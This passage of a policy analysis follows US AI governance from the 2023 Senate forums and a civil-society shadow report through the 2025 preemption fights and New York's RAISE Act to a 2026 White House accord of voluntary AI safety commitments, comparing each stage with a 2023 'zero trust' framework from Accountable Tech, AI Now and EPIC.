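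They complain that the forums gave industry privileged access and took up a year in which Congress could have legislated. They write that 41% of participants in the nine forums were affiliated with the tech industry, and link to Miller's tracker. In Miller's last published breakdown, 44 of 108 participants (41%) were from industry, but it covers only the first six forums. The final share could have been higher, because Miller thought the ninth forum, on national security, was perhaps the least balanced.

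Even 41% is not a majority, and Miller counted nearly 40 people from civil society in those six forums, although that category ranged from labor unions to the conservative Heritage Foundation. The first and most visible forum is better evidence of industry's advantage, because around 60% of its participants came from high-profile tech companies.

The contributors also note that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $64 million on lobbying the federal government in 2023, on AI and other issues, and that Schumer had received more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the sector. These figures show that the companies had access and a strong interest in the outcome, but not that anyone designed the forums to cause delay. Senators introduced several AI bills during those months, including one from the four hosts, but none of these efforts had produced a law. Eledroos asked why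 Schumer had waited until May 2024 to urge committee chairs to advance AI bills.

The contributors go too far when they write that the Senate process left out AI's effects on the environment entirely. Miller lists environmental risks among the topics of the fourth forum, and the senators proposed collecting data on the energy that data centers use. But the senators were mainly concerned with cost and competition with China, and they did not discuss emissions.

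### What changed since the framework

The table compares the eleven areas with the framework. The first five largely repeat its subjects, the next two partly overlap with them, and the last four add new ones.

| Area | Framework, August 2023 | Shadow report, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Companies prove systems are not harmful | Vendors and public authorities show why systems are beneficial |
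| Privacy | Limit data collection and secondary use | The same, with AI training named |
| Competition | Bar dominant cloud providers from owning large AI businesses | Separate cloud and AI; unwind partnerships |
| Labor | Ban fully automated hiring, firing and management | Let workers see employers' data and bargain with it |
| Consumers | Enforce existing law; give notice to users | A catalog of chatbot harms, with few specific rules |
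| Racial justice | Enforce civil rights law; ban predictive policing | Give communities a say in whether AI is used |
| Democracy | Ban AI deception that keeps people from voting | Resist corporate capture of public services |
| Immigration | Not a separate subject | Suspend AI in enforcement until it meets safeguards |
| Poverty | Not a separate subject | Forbid some high-risk uses; keep non-AI alternatives |
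| Climate | Not a separate subject | Require yearly reports on environmental costs |
| Industrial policy | Not a separate subject | Spend public money on public benefit |

The accountability chapter extends the burden of proof from vendors to public authorities as well, so a welfare office would have to justify a system it buys. Both would also have to show that a system is beneficial, not just harmless, which is closer to the test for new drugs. But "beneficial" is vaguer than the framework's detailed duties, and the contributors do not explain who would judge the benefit or how.

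The shadow report's contributors also trust audits less. They warn that even formally independent auditors may soften their findings to keep a good reputation with industry, and they do not repeat the framework's call for yearly independent audits. Instead, they want evaluations of a system's social effects, and they want workers and marginalized communities to be able to reject a system or demand changes to it. A rejected job applicant could then contest a screening tool without being its "user", which would help with one of the framework's gaps.

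On privacy, the contributors again call for binding data minimization rules and repeat the Landscape report's argument that such rules also help competition. They now say explicitly that the rules should limit the use of existing data to train AI. The framework's ban on most secondary uses might have covered training, but a company could have disputed that.

The shadow report omits some of the framework's strongest demands. Its privacy chapter includes criticism of emotion analysis and predictive policing as lacking scientific validity, but no call to ban them. The report lists Accountable Tech's petition against surveillance advertising as evidence without repeating the petition's demand, and it does not mention Section 230. Perhaps it was bound to be less precise, since 13 groups had to agree on the text within days.

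The competition chapter keeps the framework's most drastic proposal, separating ownership of cloud infrastructure from control of AI. It adds stricter merger control and rules that would let users move their data between services. It also argues that large firms are absorbing or neutralizing possible challengers such as OpenAI and Anthropic through partnerships, and calls unwinding those partnerships "only a first step".

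The labor chapter restores the Landscape report's idea that workers should gain power of their own, which the framework had left out. It proposes a federal right for workers to use employers' data collectively when they organize and negotiate.

The shadow report cites both earlier documents. The privacy chapter includes the framework in its list of 17 items, along with Accountable Tech's petition and EPIC's white paper with Consumer Reports. The competition chapter lists the Landscape report and links to that report's executive summary in its opening argument. But the contributors do not present the framework as the basis of their work, and they leave it out of the accountability list, where its argument about the burden of proof would fit best.

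On industrial policy, the contributors differed over public investment. When Hendrix suggested that they were close to the senators on this, Eledroos agreed that there was "a lot more alignment". Myers West was more skeptical and wanted the government to ask first whether AI was the right tool.

### The senators' reasons and Public Knowledge's response

The senators said they chose their approach because AI does not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction and because they wanted experts who rarely meet to challenge one another candidly. Schumer called the result "balanced" and said it was meant to "supplement, not supplant" committees' work. In 2023 he had warned against moving so fast that Congress passed flawed legislation. Rumman Chowdhury, who had briefed the senators, thought they should have engaged more with specific harms, but told Roll Call that they were unlikely to have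 advanced specific legislation in an election year.

These are fair reasons to consult widely, but they do not explain why the forums had to be private. People may speak more candidly in private, but the public then cannot check whose arguments prevailed.

Companies were much happier with the roadmap. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised it and promised to help carry it out. BSA, a trade group that represents Microsoft and Oracle among others, welcomed its focus on innovation and its support for a federal privacy law. Some civil society groups liked the privacy proposal too. Access Now, a digital rights group, commended the roadmap's attention to data minimization but still signed the shadow report.

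Public Knowledge, which had taken part in the forums, called the roadmap an important step toward bipartisan consensus but said it left key questions open. It also fully backed the shadow report's criticism of an industry-centered process and supported many of the report's goals.

Public Knowledge wanted to add openness as a twelfth area, including open-source AI research and the fair use of copyrighted material. It argued that outsiders depend on open research to discover AI's risks and build tools for holding companies to account. It also called for a dedicated digital regulator to enforce new rules. The three groups had declined to endorse a new agency in August 2023, and the shadow report does not propose one either.

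## State laws and White House policy, 2025 to December 2026

In 2023 and 2024 the three groups mostly asked Congress for new laws. In 2025 they also had to defend laws states had already passed, first against Congress and then against the White House. The threat was preemption, meaning federal action that blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject.

### The ten-year moratorium

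In May 2025 House Republicans added a preemption clause to their budget bill. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years. The House passed the bill on 22 May. The Senate's draft would have required states to accept the moratorium to receive money from a federal broadband program. Late in the negotiations, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn offered a five-year version that exempted child safety laws and other general laws, unless they placed an undue burden on AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

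EPIC and Accountable Tech both campaigned against the ban. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, called it "a gift to Big Tech" in a statement from EPIC (2025) and predicted that developers would later tell Congress their systems were too complex to regulate. Accountable Tech organized a petition in June with Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation. After the vote, Nicole Gill said in a statement from Accountable Tech (2025) that the groups opposing the ban had generated thousands of calls and messages to senators. Those calls and messages may have helped, but a 99 to 1 vote is too lopsided to credit to any one campaign.

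### Who signed which letter

The three groups never all signed the same letter in 2025, at least among five coalition letters sent between May and November:

| Date | Sent to | Accountable Tech | AI Now | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | House | No | No | Yes |
| 25 June | Senate | No | No | Yes |
| 30 June | Senate | Yes | No | No |
| 23 July | President Trump | No | No | Yes |
| 19 November | Leaders of Congress | No | Yes | Yes |

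Four of the letters share most of their text. The National Consumer Law Center published the first, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The campaign group Demand Progress published the next two under the same title, one addressed to the Senate and one to the president. The November letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), opposed an attempt to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The letter of 30 June came from a different coalition, of more than 130 organizations concerned largely with children's safety.

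Accountable Tech was running its own petition against the moratorium while EPIC was signing letters, and AI Now publicly welcomed the moratorium's defeat that July, so a group's missing signature on a letter is not evidence that it disagreed.

In the spring and summer letters, the signatories called the moratorium a "total immunity provision" and wrote that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". This was an exaggeration, because federal civil rights and consumer protection law would still have applied, as the three groups had stressed in the framework. The signatories argued more convincingly that state regulators often need transparency rules to learn how an AI system works, and can hardly enforce even their general laws against discrimination without that knowledge.

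### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that a "patchwork" of state rules slows American companies down and could let China overtake them, according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025). They also object on democratic grounds that Californians and Texans could end up living with rules made by New York legislators they cannot vote out, because a developer usually sells the same model in every state and may have to build for the strictest one. In a letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), business groups warned that a New York bill would make the state "a de facto national regulator" of AI.

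The idea has wealthy supporters. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* has 25 entries, including Meta, Microsoft, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

Opponents reply that there is no national rule to replace the state ones. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, said the real question was whether to stop the states "before the feds have solved the problem". EPIC and the letters' other signatories also wanted federal protections, but in addition to state laws. The three groups' experience supports the opponents' reply, since Congress had enacted none of their main proposals from 2023.

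The patchwork of state AI laws was also less extensive than its critics suggested. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that states had enacted only about 9% of the AI bills it tracked. Most of those laws dealt with government use of AI or state investment and put no direct duties on industry. Lawmakers were also moving from broad laws, such as Colorado's 2024 act, to narrower disclosure rules. But even a few large states can create conflicting duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that states still disagreed on key definitions and on whom their rules should cover.

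### The People's AI Action Plan

On 22 July 2025, the day before the White House released its AI Action Plan, more than 90 organizations launched a People's AI Action Plan in response. AI Now was one of the conveners and lists all three groups as members. Kak and Myers West, by then AI Now's co-executive directors, said the White House plan served companies that wanted AI "used on us, not by us".

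The People's AI Action Plan has a short shared mission, to put public well-being and shared prosperity ahead of corporate profit, and leaves specific proposals to its members. Common Dreams (2025) reported that the coalition's website highlighted work by all three groups. The site lists both the framework and the shadow report among members' proposals. The listing kept both documents in circulation, but it doesn't mean that 90 organizations endorsed a ban on cloud providers owning AI businesses.

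In June 2025, AI Now had published *Artificial Power*, its 2025 Landscape report, by Kate Brennan, Kak and Myers West. They still saw the power of the largest companies as the central problem, and they called for a "zero trust" policy agenda, the phrase the three groups had used in 2023. But the 2023 report was mostly about what regulators and legislators could do, with worker organizing as one supporting tactic. In 2025 organizing became a main strategy, and AI Now questioned more openly whether public policy should center on AI at all. In July the coalition similarly said that teachers, workers and affected communities should be able to decide that some AI technologies "are never used at all".

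The White House plan confirmed some of the groups' fears. According to EPIC's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, and to limit funding if those rules might make the funding less effective. The Senate had rejected a similar threat to state funding three weeks earlier.

### Two bills in New York

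The framework would have placed duties on makers of large AI models and makers of automated decision systems. In June 2025, New York's legislature was considering a separate bill for each, and the groups supported different ones.

Accountable Tech backed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covers the largest developers and addresses catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Both houses passed it on 12 June. In a statement from Accountable Tech (2025), Gill urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it and said the bill's safety standards were already "commonplace in other industries".

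EPIC backed the New York AI Act, which covers automated decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care. EPIC's *New York Artificial Intelligence Act (S1169A) Memo of Support* (2025) called the bill a strong framework for accountability where systems make "life-altering decisions". The state Senate passed this bill on 12 June as well, leaving the Assembly only five days to act before its session ended (EPIC, 2025). Senator Markey's office later listed EPIC among the endorsers of a federal bill with similar aims, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2025.

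Neither EPIC nor AI Now appears to have taken a public position on RAISE. The choice of bills fits the groups' histories. EPIC had written about discrimination by automated systems for years. Accountable Tech was a campaign group, and RAISE was the higher-profile bill.

The original RAISE bill was closer to the framework than the law New York enacted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that the version passed in June would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. An earlier text also required yearly independent audits. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, business groups objected to those audits and to the possibility that developers would need approval before release. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argued that the bill punished developers for what criminals did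 with their tools.

Opponents of RAISE also spent heavily. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for it, a political action committee backed by Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman made Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, its first named target.

Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it substantially. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). They must also publish safety plans, follow them and review them every year. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists these duties but no ban on releasing dangerous models. The plans must describe how a developer uses third parties to assess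 catastrophic risk, which is a much weaker requirement than a yearly independent audit. A new state office, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the final act borrows much of its text from a California law, SB-53, and described both laws' approach as "trust but verify". The three groups had named their framework after the opposite idea. Carnegie also concluded that developers did not yet face the heavy extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted, because the two states' laws are so similar.

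### The December 2025 executive order

Preemption also failed in the defense bill. In December 2025, President Trump then signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The campaign group Issue One said the order targeted "nearly every existing state AI consumer protection law". The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money, according to The Tech Oversight Project, reviving a threat that the Senate had removed from the budget bill in July.

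Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or make it too expensive for the state to keep. Hochul still signed RAISE within days of the order, and states went on considering AI bills in 2026.

AI Now and EPIC also founded Tech Watch, with the Consumer Federation of America and Reset.Tech, to support state attorneys general in cases against large technology companies. Tech Watch sends them a monthly newsletter on enforcement, new rules and research, with issues running to at least May 2026. This work applies the framework's first principle, to enforce existing law, in the states at a time when the federal government had become less receptive.

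### The end of Accountable Tech

Accountable Tech is not among Tech Watch's founders, and it has closed. Gill announced in an undated notice, *A message from Accountable Tech*, that the group was winding down after five years and directing its efforts to its partner Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition. Gill wrote that young people would lead any victory over Big Tech because they had grown up with its products.

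Accountable Tech probably closed in the second half of 2025. The newest item in its *Newsroom* is its statement of 1 July on the Senate vote, and the group joined the People's AI Action Plan three weeks later. It did not sign the November letter against preemption, though Design It For Us did.

The other two groups remain active. AI Now's People's AI Assembly took place in October 2026. That month, EPIC, the League of Women Voters and another group sued the federal government over its collection of voter records, according to EPIC's *Press Releases*.

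EPIC also testified at a New York City Council hearing on a series of AI bills on 5 October. EPIC (2026) reported that representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered questions there under oath. None could put a number on the risk of a catastrophe or confirm that their company had insurance against causing one. EPIC argued that the council should address harms "already affecting New Yorkers", a phrase from the title of its account.

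### The White House accord

Six days before that hearing, the White House published an agreement much like the voluntary commitments the three groups had opposed in 2023. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later reports) signed it on 29 September 2026.

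The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). They are to hire the outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

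Neither AI Now nor EPIC appears to have commented publicly on the accord, and Accountable Tech had closed. In February 2024, Gill had responded to an earlier voluntary pledge, on AI and elections, by criticizing how companies had rushed out the technology (Accountable Tech, 2024). Applying the groups' 2023 arguments to the accord is therefore inference, but several of them fit closely.

If the companies choose and pay their auditors, these will be second-party audits, even if they are called independent. Kak and Myers West's complaint about missing standards also applies, because the accord's timetable has companies hire auditors before the control standards are in place. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

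Avani Desai, whose company sells accredited AI assessments, calls the gap a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The company would gain from stricter rules about who may do these assessments, but the question is fair.

The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments, which set no deadline for hiring outside auditors. An audit can be useful even when the client pays for it. Listed companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors rely on the results, but the law requires those audits, sets standards for them and punishes auditors who break the rules. While the accord is voluntary, a company that hires a lenient auditor breaks no law, but the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, which could bring it closer to the system for financial audits.

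Government oversight also has a problem with independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that officials at the federal center for AI standards had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The framework relied on regulators to approve systems but included no plan for protecting them from political pressure.

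### Where the framework's demands stand in law

The FTC still has the consumer protection and competition powers that the three groups wanted it to use on AI, but the administration's priorities have changed. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the agency to review enforcement actions from the Biden years and set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". EPIC warned that reading this instruction broadly would put business interests ahead of consumers. The instruction particularly threatens the algorithm deletion orders that the three groups had praised in their framework.

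Congress has not enacted any of the framework's five outright bans, but one narrower proposal has largely become federal law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. It passed with bipartisan support and was not part of any wider plan to regulate AI.

The proposal to separate cloud and AI businesses has made no progress. Google still owns both, and the administration negotiated the accord with Google as an AI developer without asking it to give up either business.

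Proving that a general-purpose model is safe before release remains voluntary at the federal level. New York came closest to requiring something similar with the release ban in the first version of the RAISE Act. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.
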